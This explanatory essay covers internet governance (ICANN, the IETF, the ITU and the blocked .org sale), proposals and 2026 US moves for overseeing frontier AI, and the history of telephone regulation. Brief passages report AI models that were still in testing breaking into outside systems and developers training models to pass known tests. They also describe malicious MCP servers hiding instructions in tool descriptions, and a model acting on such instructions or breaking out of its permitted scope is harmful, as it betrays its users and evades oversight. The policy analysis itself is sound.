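ICANN governs mainly through contracts. A registry, the organisation that runs a domain ending such as .com or .org, agrees to pay fees, meet technical requirements and ask ICANN's permission before it changes hands. ICANN can end the contract if the registry breaks it. National endings mostly work differently, and ICANN has been reluctant to interfere with them. When Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru in 2022, it refused and said it had to stay neutral.

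Committees of registries, businesses, non-commercial users and others develop ICANN's policies, and its board approves them. Governments sit on an advisory committee. Since 2016, five groups, including that committee, have been able to jointly remove directors or reject a budget.

People harmed by ICANN's decisions can also go to an independent panel of arbitrators, who judge whether ICANN broke its own bylaws. Amazon applied in 2012 to run the domain ending .amazon, and Brazil and Peru, which share the Amazon region, objected. ICANN's board followed the governments' advice and rejected the application. In 2017 a panel ruled that the board should have looked for good public-policy reasons itself instead of deferring to governments, which have no automatic veto at ICANN. Amazon eventually got the name.

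### Where states vote

Governments have much more power at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that began in 1865 with the telegraph. Each of its more than 190 member states has one vote on treaties. Companies and universities can join the technical work but can't vote on treaties. The ITU does well at dividing up radio frequencies because interference hurts every state, and each state can enforce the agreement at home through the licenses it issues for transmitters.

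In December 2012, member states of the International Telecommunication Union met in Dubai to revise a treaty on international telecommunications, and some wanted it to cover parts of internet governance. The conference usually worked by consensus, but on the last evening the states voted 77 to 33 for a disputed passage about their access to telecommunications services. Only 89 of the 144 states entitled to sign the treaty did so. The United States and its allies refused, so the revised treaty did not bind the countries whose companies ran much of the internet.

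| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | What it can do if someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Any individual | Rough consensus | Nothing, though the product may not connect |
| W3C | Organisations that pay a fee | Consensus, or one vote each | Nothing, though the product may not connect |
| ICANN | Companies, engineers, users and advising governments | Committees propose, the board approves | End a contract |
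| ITU | States, with companies in technical work | Consensus, or one vote per state | Rely on states to enforce treaties they have joined |

### The word "multistakeholder"

Supporters describe ICANN and similar bodies as examples of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part and governments do not decide alone. Mueller admires the institutions but dislikes the term. He says nobody used it when founding the IETF or ICANN. It came from United Nations summits in the 1990s, and the internet's engineers adopted it between 2002 and 2005 to defend ICANN against governments that wanted to take over. He argues that any organisation can claim to be multistakeholder by inviting many kinds of people, without revealing who decides or how. He would rather speak openly of self-governance by people who do not represent states.

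Huston (2025), in *Internet Governance*, makes almost the opposite complaint, that self-governance left private companies free to neglect the public interest and helped Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta become globally dominant. Geoff Huston is chief scientist of APNIC, the non-profit that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. He thinks companies put their shareholders first unless a regulator can punish them, and he expects governments to take back control through treaties and national rules.

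Huston blames these bodies for failing at a job they were never given. ICANN's bylaws forbid it to regulate content, and the IETF has no authority over mergers, prices or security failures in finished products. The dominance of a few companies is therefore poor evidence that internet bodies coordinate badly, and much better evidence that regulation is needed even when they coordinate well. Mueller's question about who decides also applies within these bodies' own field, and an attempt to sell .org answered it unusually clearly.

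### The sale of .org

The Public Interest Registry, a non-profit that belongs to the Internet Society, runs the .org domain used by charities and campaign groups around the world. The Internet Society gets most of its income from the registry and uses some of it to support the IETF. In June 2019 ICANN renewed the registry's contract and removed the cap on its price increases. That November the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private-equity firm, for $1.135 billion.

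The trustees had a respectable reason to sell, because investing the proceeds would give the Internet Society a steady income that did not depend on one product. But the registry would become a for-profit business, and its customers feared higher prices and less protection for unpopular groups. Ethos promised to keep price rises to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still have let prices more than double (1.1⁸ = 2.14).

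The people who used .org had no vote on the sale of its registry. The Internet Society's trustees could have stopped the sale, but they had approved it. A court in Pennsylvania, where the registry was incorporated, would have had to approve its conversion into a for-profit business. ICANN could block the sale because the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. California's attorney general had no direct authority over the registry but supervised ICANN as a California charity.

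ICANN's board postponed its decision several times while campaigners protested. On April 15, 2020, the attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged the board to reject the sale and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect non-profit users. Two weeks later the board refused consent, objecting that the registry would have to serve investors and carry $360 million of debt.

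The seller and the registry were both non-profits, but that did not prevent the deal, since a charity may sell a business for a fair price. ICANN blocked it using a contractual veto, under pressure from an official who could take ICANN to court. That protection was not especially dependable, because ICANN had lifted the price limit less than a year earlier. If the Internet Society had owned .org outright, with no contract restricting a sale, only the Pennsylvania authorities could have blocked it.

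## Whether the internet standards model fits frontier AI

Vinton Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP in the 1970s and now works at Google, and Mallik Tatipamula of the equipment maker Ericsson have called for an "IETF for AI". Their post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog, *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, proposes that this body write common rules so that different companies' AI systems can work together. Neutral registries would keep track of models and agents, much as ICANN coordinates internet names and addresses. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* essay, Sam Altman also listed ICANN as one possible model for overseeing AI internationally.

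Tatipamula and Cerf argue that people around the world trusted and adopted the internet's protocols because neutral institutions looked after them and no company or government controlled them. Since a few large companies control AI, they conclude that it needs the same kind of institutions.

In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society, rejects the comparison between internet governance and AI governance. He thinks ICANN and the IETF succeeded because of unusual conditions: a research network was becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over its administration, and engineers had been debating for years how to run it. The only lesson he would apply to AI is that civil society should share in decisions.

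Sophia Bekele mistook Mok for a supporter of the ICANN model and replied in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* on CircleID. She has a stake in the matter because her company applied to run the domain ending .africa and lost it to a rival. An independent panel ruled that the board had broken ICANN's bylaws, but the company still did not get the name. A court then held that the company could not sue because it had told the panel it had no other forum. Bekele also cites another company that won its case and $235,000 in fees but never got the endings .inc, .llc and .llp.

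Amazon got its domain after winning its appeal, but other winners did not get theirs. This suggests that ICANN's appeals are unreliable, though it doesn't prove that ICANN chose the wrong applicants. An AI body that copied ICANN would need a panel with the power to reverse its decisions.

The internet bodies also get credit in this analogy for TCP/IP, which publicly funded researchers had developed before the IETF existed. An IETF for AI would likewise write rules for technology that others had developed, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still decide what to research.

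### What developers gain from compatibility

Network operators adopted common standards because doing so let each operator's customers reach everyone else's. Joining two separate networks of 1,000 users each raises the number of pairs of users who can communicate from 999,000 to 1,999,000, so customers of an operator that stays out can reach about half as many people.

Connecting two chatbots with 1,000 users each brings almost no benefit. Someone who asks Claude to summarise a contract does not care whether ChatGPT uses the same internal format. An AI developer may even prefer incompatibility, since customers who cannot move their data and settings are less likely to leave.

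Agents are different, because an agent that books a trip has to use airlines' and hotels' systems and may have to negotiate with another company's agent. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to agree on how agents connect. They have no similar reason to agree on safety testing, because their products still work even if one company tests a model for six weeks and another for two.

### A chokepoint like the root

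ICANN's power over registries depends on everyone needing the same root list. Mok points out that this also gives ICANN a steady income, since companies pay for each name. But an AI model doesn't have to be on any list to work. Mok doubts that any sane person wants "one world, one AI", and most governments would prefer a choice of suppliers.

The registries that Tatipamula and Cerf propose could gain some power if banks, shops and websites refused to deal with unregistered agents. The operator of a fraudulent agent could then lose its registration and much of its business. But this would not affect a developer that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally.

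The closest equivalent in AI to the DNS root is the supply of advanced chips, which depends on TSMC and on ASML's machines. Governments already use this chokepoint when they impose export controls. A non-profit could run a licensing system for chips, but only if the American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments gave it the authority, much as the US Commerce Department gave ICANN its role.

### Protocols and limits

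A limit changes companies' incentives because it stops them from doing something they want to do, whereas a protocol describes how to do something they already want to do.

Suppose two developers have models ready in January and safety researchers want both to wait until April. Neither falls behind if both wait, but if only one does, the other can take its customers for three months, so each has a reason to break an agreement to wait. A developer that breaks from a shared protocol hurts itself, because its product no longer connects with the others. The IETF's rule on third-party cookies was closer to a limit like this delay than to a protocol, and browser makers ignored it.

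Rough consensus would also be a poor way to set the limit, because the acceptable risk of a catastrophe is not an engineering question. The IETF's mailing lists are open to anyone, so a detailed discussion there of how to test a model for help with biological weapons could help an attacker.

Standards engineers could still help by defining how to count the operations in a training run, what an incident report must contain, or how to prove a chip's location. A government would have to choose the limit on operations and enforce it.

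### Agents, consent and identity

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is the best example of the internet standards model working in AI. It lets an AI application use outside software and data. A company that wants to offer its calendar to AI applications runs a small program called an MCP server. The application gets a list of tools from the server, such as "create event", with the information each one needs. When a user asks to schedule a meeting, the model chooses a tool and fills in the details, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result.

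A common protocol reduces the work of connecting ten assistants to a hundred services from up to 1,000 separate connectors (10 × 100) to 110 implementations (10 + 100), because each assistant and each service needs to support the protocol only once. OpenAI adopted its rival's protocol within about four months, and Google soon followed.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, among others. Paying members decide the budget, while each project's maintainers keep control of its technical direction. This arrangement resembles the World Wide Web Consortium more than the IETF, because companies buy their seats, but Anthropic no longer owns the protocol its competitors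 depend on. Google had already given the Linux Foundation Agent2Agent, its protocol for communication between agents.

Developers have therefore voluntarily created much of what Tatipamula and Cerf asked for. But wide adoption of a protocol also spreads its weaknesses. The first version of MCP had no standard way to check whether a remote user had permission to use a tool. A malicious server can also hide instructions in a tool's description, and the model may follow them.

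The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up some of these problems in early 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on standards for how AI agents prove their identity, get permission to act and resist hijacking. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow it here because few customers want an agent that can be hijacked.

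In 2025 the IETF set up a group called AI Preferences to design a standard way for website owners to state whether developers may train AI on their pages. The owner would put the statement in a file that web crawlers already read, or send it along with each page. The group missed its first deadline, August 2025, partly because publishers, search engines and AI companies disagreed about which uses to distinguish. A crawler that ignores the statement still receives the page, so the standard would mainly help developers that want to comply, like the Swiss team behind Apertus, and courts or legislators that decide to make such statements binding.

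### Late standards in Europe

The European Union has tried to combine technical standards with compulsory limits. Its AI Act imposes duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but leaves much of the detail to European standards. A company that follows those standards is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duties.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two official standards organisations, to write technical standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work. The EU then amended the Act to delay the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission had given the missing standards as a main reason for the delay. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that these duties would apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending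 on the system. Most had been due in August 2026, so they were delayed by at least sixteen months.

The committees had the difficult job of turning legal duties about safety and fundamental rights into requirements that an engineer could check. Their record doesn't prove that every AI standard will be slow. MCP spread in months, but it was one company's finished design, and competitors wanted to use it. Agreement takes much longer when a standard will restrict the companies that help write it. Even the IETF, which mostly avoids such restrictions, typically takes years to finish a document, and by then most of the AI models that a limit was meant to cover would be obsolete.

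### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes a "standards body" that has little in common with the IETF. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry funds it to police itself under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also approves its rules. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, and it can fine or expel them.

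The AI body would work in stages:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model that reaches the threshold counts as "frontier", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are open.
2. The developer gives the body access up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
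4. Once the tests prove reliable, a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weakness.

Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter. The body would at first consult developers about the tests, but would later write secret ones so that developers could not train models to pass them. Models below the threshold would be exempt. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that independent members should form a majority of the board and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

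The body Hassabis proposes would begin by coordinating developers and later regulate them. It could eventually keep a model off the American market, which no internet standards body can do. Hassabis would also let it coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. That would address Anthropic's complaint that slowing down alone does no good, but competitors that jointly delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. American courts have shielded some stock-exchange rules from that law largely because the SEC supervises the exchanges, so a coordinated slowdown may legally require government supervision.

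Testing shortly before release also comes too late for some dangers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), models that OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing broke into outside systems that summer. Kahn points out in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that a government could develop a dangerous model for its own use and never sell it in the United States. A foreign developer could also publish a model's weights on a foreign website, where Americans could download them.

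### Who pays the examiner

Hassabis expects most of the body's funding to come from AI companies, since it would need expensive experts and a lot of compute. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three former officials and policy researchers and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them.

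The comparison with rating agencies is only partly fair, because an issuer could switch to another agency if it expected a better grade, but a developer could not choose between testers if the law recognised only one. FINRA is a closer comparison, and its record is mixed. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy that works with securities lawyers identified at least 13 that qualified. A former head of enforcement said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply.

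An AI body might depend more on each member than FINRA does. FINRA has thousands of members, so losing one would have little effect on its budget. If five developers funded an AI body equally, each would provide 20% of its budget, and any of them could threaten to leave while membership was voluntary. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would go further by letting only neutral funders pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This seems a good division, because it leaves the largest bill with the companies. The proposal also notes that evaluators now see models at the developers' discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. Even an evaluator with generous neutral funding would be weak if a developer could refuse it access.

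Industry funding may also favour large companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would help most of them, but not a small company whose models become too capable to qualify.

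### Amodei's agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can use it. Axios reports that the agency could block model releases from its first day. It would not need to wait for developers to volunteer, and Congress could fund it without their money.

A publicly owned examiner would still face the shortage of expertise. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and grounded the aircraft only after two crashes killed 346 people. AI testers would probably rely on developers' staff even more, because AI testing is a younger science. Developers can also change a model every few weeks, whereas an aircraft stays largely the same after certification.

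Even so, Amodei's design is better suited to severe risks, because a developer that expects to fail a voluntary test has a reason not to take it. The advantage of Hassabis's design is that work could start without Congress. Yoshua Bengio accepts that practical argument, but told Kahn's readers that the proposal needs "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to compulsory testing.

### From the June order to the autumn accord

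President Trump abandoned an AI order in the spring of 2026 and had signed a weaker one by June 2 (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The abandoned draft would have required a 90-day government review of powerful models before release. The Next Web reports that the signed order replaced this with a voluntary 30-day window, after AI companies objected that compulsory testing would slow American innovation.

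That month the government went far beyond its own order by using export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Axios also reports that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. The state could evidently halt a release when it wanted to, but developers had no published rule for when it would. This helps explain why their chief executives were asking for a regulator.

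Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent body like FINRA. Officials circulated a draft order to create one, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's later reporting, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

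Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. 李 reports that its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says it would have no government oversight. It would therefore lack the supervision that distinguishes FINRA from a trade association.

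On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". PYMNTS notes that the accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits.

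| Arrangement | Who runs it | Can it block a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A mostly independent board under federal oversight | Only after testing becomes compulsory | Proposed |
| Amodei's agency | The federal government | Yes, from the start | Proposed |
| June executive order | The federal government | No, the review is voluntary | Signed |
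| White House accord | The companies, with outside evaluators | No | Signed by six companies |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Developers | Not unless they agree to obey it | Planned |

A few days after the accord, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton has experience supervising FINRA as a former chair of the SEC. In Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, predicts that Clayton will let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation and then consider whether the government needs more power over it.

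The companies hoped to launch their authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but had not announced its opening by early December. Neither Hassabis's body nor Amodei's agency existed by then. A developer could leave the planned authority and keep selling its models, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA loses the right to deal with the public.

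## How telecommunications has been regulated

Unlike members of the AI developers' planned authority, telephone companies cannot opt out of regulation. Since the nineteenth century, governments have either run telephone networks themselves or regulated private companies by setting their prices, deciding whom they must serve, and requiring them to share their wires with competitors.

### Natural monopoly

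The usual reason for treating telephones differently from other businesses is that the network is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose that wiring a town of 100,000 households costs $10 million a year, however many people use the wires, and that each household served adds $50.

| Companies, each with its own wires | Cost of wires | Cost of serving households | Total | Cost per household |
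|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million | $150 |
| 2 | $20 million | $5 million | $25 million | $250 |
| 4 | $40 million | $5 million | $45 million | $450 |

Service costs least when one company provides it, but without rivals that company could charge much more than $150. Regulators try to limit the price while keeping the low cost.

Early telephone networks may not have worked this way. After AT&T's main patents expired in the 1890s, hundreds of independent companies entered the business. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that more than half of American towns with over 5,000 people had competing networks by 1902, and that the number of telephones grew by 20% a year instead of 6%. By 1907 AT&T's market share had fallen to about half. Government data from 1916 show that larger companies had higher costs per telephone. Operators connected calls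 by hand, and each could reach only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more exchanges and expensive cables between them.

These data weaken the case for one national company more than the case for one company per town. They compare small companies with large ones, which served big cities where everything cost more, and they do not show what two companies would have spent wiring the same streets. Customers also disliked having two networks, because a shop needed two telephones to reach everyone. But a government could solve that problem by requiring the companies to connect their networks.

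### State operation

Most countries outside the United States put telephones under the ministry that already ran the post and telegraph. In Britain, a court ruled in 1880 that a telephone was legally a telegraph, so private firms needed a licence from the Post Office. Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That* recounts that the Post Office bought the last large private telephone company in 1912.

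A ministry could direct investment, prices and research without negotiating with an owner. But telephone exchanges competed with schools and armies for public money, and in the decades after the Second World War customers in Britain and France often waited many months for a line. Britain began selling its state telephone company, British Telecom, to private investors in 1984.

The United States government took control of the telephones at the end of July 1918 and kept it for one year. Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, had wanted to do this since 1913, and the First World War gave him the opportunity. He had nobody who knew how to run a telephone system, so he told the companies' managers and staff to carry on, and later put a board of industry executives in charge.

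AT&T got excellent terms. The government promised to pay the company's taxes, keep its property in repair, maintain its dividend of $8 a share and cover any losses. Burleson, who believed in a single national system, encouraged competing companies to merge and approved 34 mergers. He introduced a charge for connecting new telephones, which AT&T had long wanted, and raised long-distance prices by 20%. Together with increases in local prices, these changes cost customers about $50 million. The system still lost money, and the Treasury paid AT&T $9 million and other companies about $4 million.

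By June 1919 the war was over and almost nobody wanted federal control to continue. Customers had expected lower prices from an operator that did not seek profit, state regulators resented losing their power over local prices, and telephone workers in New England had gone on strike after Burleson resisted their pay demands. The companies lobbied to get their networks back, and Congress returned them on July 31.

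Janson and Yoo conclude that governments have difficulty running industries that change quickly and need constant investment. One year of wartime inflation is weak evidence for that. AT&T blamed the losses on wage and material costs, which rose faster than prices could, and a private operator would have had the same trouble. The episode is more useful as a warning about relying on the industry for expertise. Burleson came to regard AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, as his "confidential adviser", and AT&T emerged with fewer competitors and higher prices.

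### A private monopoly under regulation

After bankers put Vail in charge of AT&T in 1907, he bought competitors or divided territory with them, and accepted government regulation of prices in return. The Justice Department objected to the purchases. In the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, AT&T promised to stop buying direct competitors, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines.

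Many historians consider the commitment ineffective, since AT&T could keep what it had already bought and could still buy companies that did not compete with it. But Janson and Yoo think it slowed the mergers until Burleson revived them. AT&T had about 80% of the market by 1934.

City councils were the first to regulate telephone prices, and they did it badly. Jamison's *Disbanding the Federal Communications Commission* explains that they knew much less about the business than the companies did, and that some were corrupt. A council could also approve a price, wait until the company had laid its wires, and then cut the price. Investors who expected this would put up less money. State legislatures therefore created expert commissions whose members could not easily be dismissed and whose decisions companies could challenge in court.

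The Communications Act of 1934 created a federal equivalent of the state commissions, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It regulated interstate and international calls and licensed radio stations, while the states continued to regulate local service. Jamison now wants to abolish the FCC because the monopolies it was designed to oversee no longer exist, but accepts that independent commissions were an improvement on regulation by politicians.

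### The price formula

Regulators worked out how much revenue a company needed in a year, and then approved prices that would bring in that amount:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (invested capital × permitted return)

Suppose a company spends $500 million a year on wages, repairs and other operating costs, its equipment loses $100 million in value, and it pays $50 million in taxes. It has $1 billion invested in its network, and the regulator permits an 8% return on that investment, or $80 million. Its allowed revenue is 500 + 100 + 50 + 80 = $730 million. If it has two million customers, each pays an average of $365 a year.

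Only invested capital earns a return, so the company can increase its profit by investing more, even when a cheaper method would do. For example, it might have to choose between buying a switching machine for $100 million, which will last ten years, and paying human operators $12 million a year. In its first year, the machine would add $18 million to customers' bills: $10 million for depreciation and $8 million for the return. The operators would add only $12 million, but the company would earn nothing on their wages. If investors finance the machine at 6%, or $6 million, the owners gain $2 million that year by choosing the more expensive option. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962.

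The incentive to overinvest disappears if the permitted return is no higher than what investors demand, but a company will invest too little if the return is lower. A regulator can also refuse to count wasteful investments, though it then has to know the network almost as well as the company does. In practice, prices often stayed the same for years between reviews, and a company could keep any savings it made in the meantime.

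Britain built this delay into its pricing rules. On the advice of the economist Stephen Littlechild, the government let the newly privatised British Telecom raise its average prices each year by up to inflation minus three percentage points. With inflation at 5%, prices could rise by 2%. The company kept any further savings until the next review, so it had little reason to buy unnecessary machines. But it could also save money by letting service get worse, so a regulator who caps prices must also monitor quality.

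### Common carriage and net neutrality

A common carrier is a business that must by law serve anyone on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. English courts began imposing this duty on people who transported goods in the late Middle Ages, because a merchant could not trade if the only local carrier refused to serve him. A common carrier may charge more for a service that costs more to provide, but it must treat similar customers alike. It need not be a monopoly, and many railways and trucking firms were common carriers without protection from competition.

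American telephone companies have had this duty for more than a century. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) argues that the duty helped the internet grow, because researchers could use ordinary telephone lines for the ARPANET instead of building their own. But the duty traditionally protected customers, not competitors. In the 1880s the Supreme Court held that railways had to carry passengers but could turn away rival parcel companies, and courts later applied the same reasoning to long-distance telephone lines.

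Americans have argued for two decades over whether internet providers should be common carriers too. Net neutrality is the principle that a provider should not block, slow down or favour particular websites and services. Under American law a "telecommunications service" is subject to common carriage, but an "information service", which lets customers store, process or retrieve information, is not. Broadband providers offer some of both, and the FCC has changed how it classifies them several times.

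The FCC first issued voluntary net neutrality principles in 2005 and tried to enforce them against a provider in 2008, according to Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*. A court ruled that the FCC lacked the authority to enforce them. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted binding rules. It reversed them under President Trump in 2018 and restored them under President Biden in April 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

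A federal appeals court struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules on January 2, 2025. Courts used to accept any reasonable agency interpretation of an ambiguous law, and on that basis the Supreme Court let the FCC treat cable broadband as an information service in 2005. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* explains that the appeals judges therefore had to decide for themselves what the law meant, and they decided that broadband is an information service. Supporters of the rules chose not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

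The FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts, as Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) points out. California and some other states still enforce their own net neutrality laws, and traditional telephone service is still subject to common carriage rules. The FCC had tried to fit broadband into categories that Congress wrote for an older technology, and its rules lasted only as long as the president's party and the courts agreed with its reading of the law.

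### Bell Labs

AT&T and its subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System, also ran Bell Labs, which was probably the most productive industrial laboratory in the world. They founded it in 1925, and by 1950 it employed 6,000 people, a third of them professional scientists and engineers. Its researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell, founded information theory, and later wrote the Unix operating system. Work done there has won nine Nobel Prizes.

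Telephone customers paid for most of AT&T's research and development. The local Bell companies gave AT&T a percentage of their revenue, and part of that went to research. AT&T's equipment-making subsidiary, Western Electric, financed much of the product development. Regulators let the Bell companies recover these costs through telephone prices. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* puts the contribution to research and development at a few pennies of every dollar spent on toll calls. Because this income was dependable, managers could support work that might not pay off for decades.

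The public therefore funded the laboratory without controlling it. Regulators approved the prices, but AT&T's managers set the research agenda and decided what to release. In 1934 the Bell Labs engineer Clarence Hickman built an answering machine. AT&T kept it secret, fearing that people would use the telephone less if they could be recorded.

Bell Labs is good evidence that a regulated monopoly can pay for excellent long-term research, but it is only one laboratory, and an unusual one. AT&T had a practical reason to study physics because it needed better cables, switches and amplifiers for its own network. Another company with equally dependable income might not have spent it on research.

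### The 1956 patent order

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing the two of monopolising telephone equipment. The Defense Department wanted to keep the Bell System together because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. AT&T suggested a milder remedy in 1954, and the government accepted much the same terms in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents without charge, except to three large companies that already had agreements with it.

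The order covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. AT&T had charged between 1% and 6% of the price of each product that used them. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) examined what other inventors did with the patents. New patents have to cite the older ones they build on, so the researchers used citations to measure further invention. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other companies, matched by year, technical field and number of citations before the lawsuit.

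Other companies cited the Bell patents and the comparison patents at almost the same rate from 1949 to 1954. They then cited the Bell patents more often, and over the first five years citations to those patents were 17% higher than the comparison predicted, or about 1,000 extra citations. Start-ups and individual inventors cited them 32% more, but large, established companies only about 6% more.

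All of the measurable increase came from outside telecommunications, where 58% of the patents had their main use. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) confirmed this in the published version of the study. Telecommunications probably saw no measurable increase because companies could now use Bell's designs for free to make telephone equipment but still had almost nobody to sell it to, since the local Bell companies bought from Western Electric.

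The matching makes this fairly strong evidence, although patent examiners add some citations themselves. It is less informative about how such an order affects the company that must give its patents away, because AT&T could not enter the industries that benefited and its regulated telephone income continued as before. Even so, Watzinger and colleagues found that Bell built on its own patents somewhat less afterwards and shifted its research towards telecommunications. A developer that depended on income from its inventions might cut its research much more if it expected to lose exclusive rights to them.

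### Opening the network to rivals' equipment

AT&T did not let customers attach other companies' devices to its lines. It even fought the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing, and lost in court in 1956. The FCC ruled more broadly in 1968, in a case about the Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio. It decided that customers could attach any device that did not harm the network.

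AT&T responded by requiring customers to rent a protective adapter from it. During the 1970s the FCC replaced the adapter with a standard telephone jack and technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. Without them, AT&T could have used its claims about safety to keep competitors out.

The number of companies in the equipment industry nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, according to Lawrence in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* Lawrence, who was policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also credits the Carterfone decision with "entirely new inventions" such as the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem. That goes too far, since Hickman had built his answering machine 34 years earlier, and the decision let people buy one from a company that wanted to sell it.

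### The breakup

Competitors continued to complain that AT&T would not connect their equipment or their long-distance services to its local networks. The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. By then the Bell System employed a million people, provided more than 85% of local telephone service, and held over 80% of both the long-distance and equipment markets.

William Baxter, who took charge of the case in 1981, believed that regulation itself encouraged the abuse. If regulators limit the profit on local calls, a company can earn more by using its local lines to help its less tightly regulated businesses. The FCC had spent decades forbidding AT&T to do this. Baxter wanted to remove the incentive by separating the natural monopoly from the businesses that could be competitive.

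AT&T agreed to the breakup in January 1982, and it took effect on January 1, 1984. Seven new regional companies took over the local networks. They had to connect all long-distance companies on equal terms and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The local companies were now free to buy equipment from other suppliers, and the share they bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

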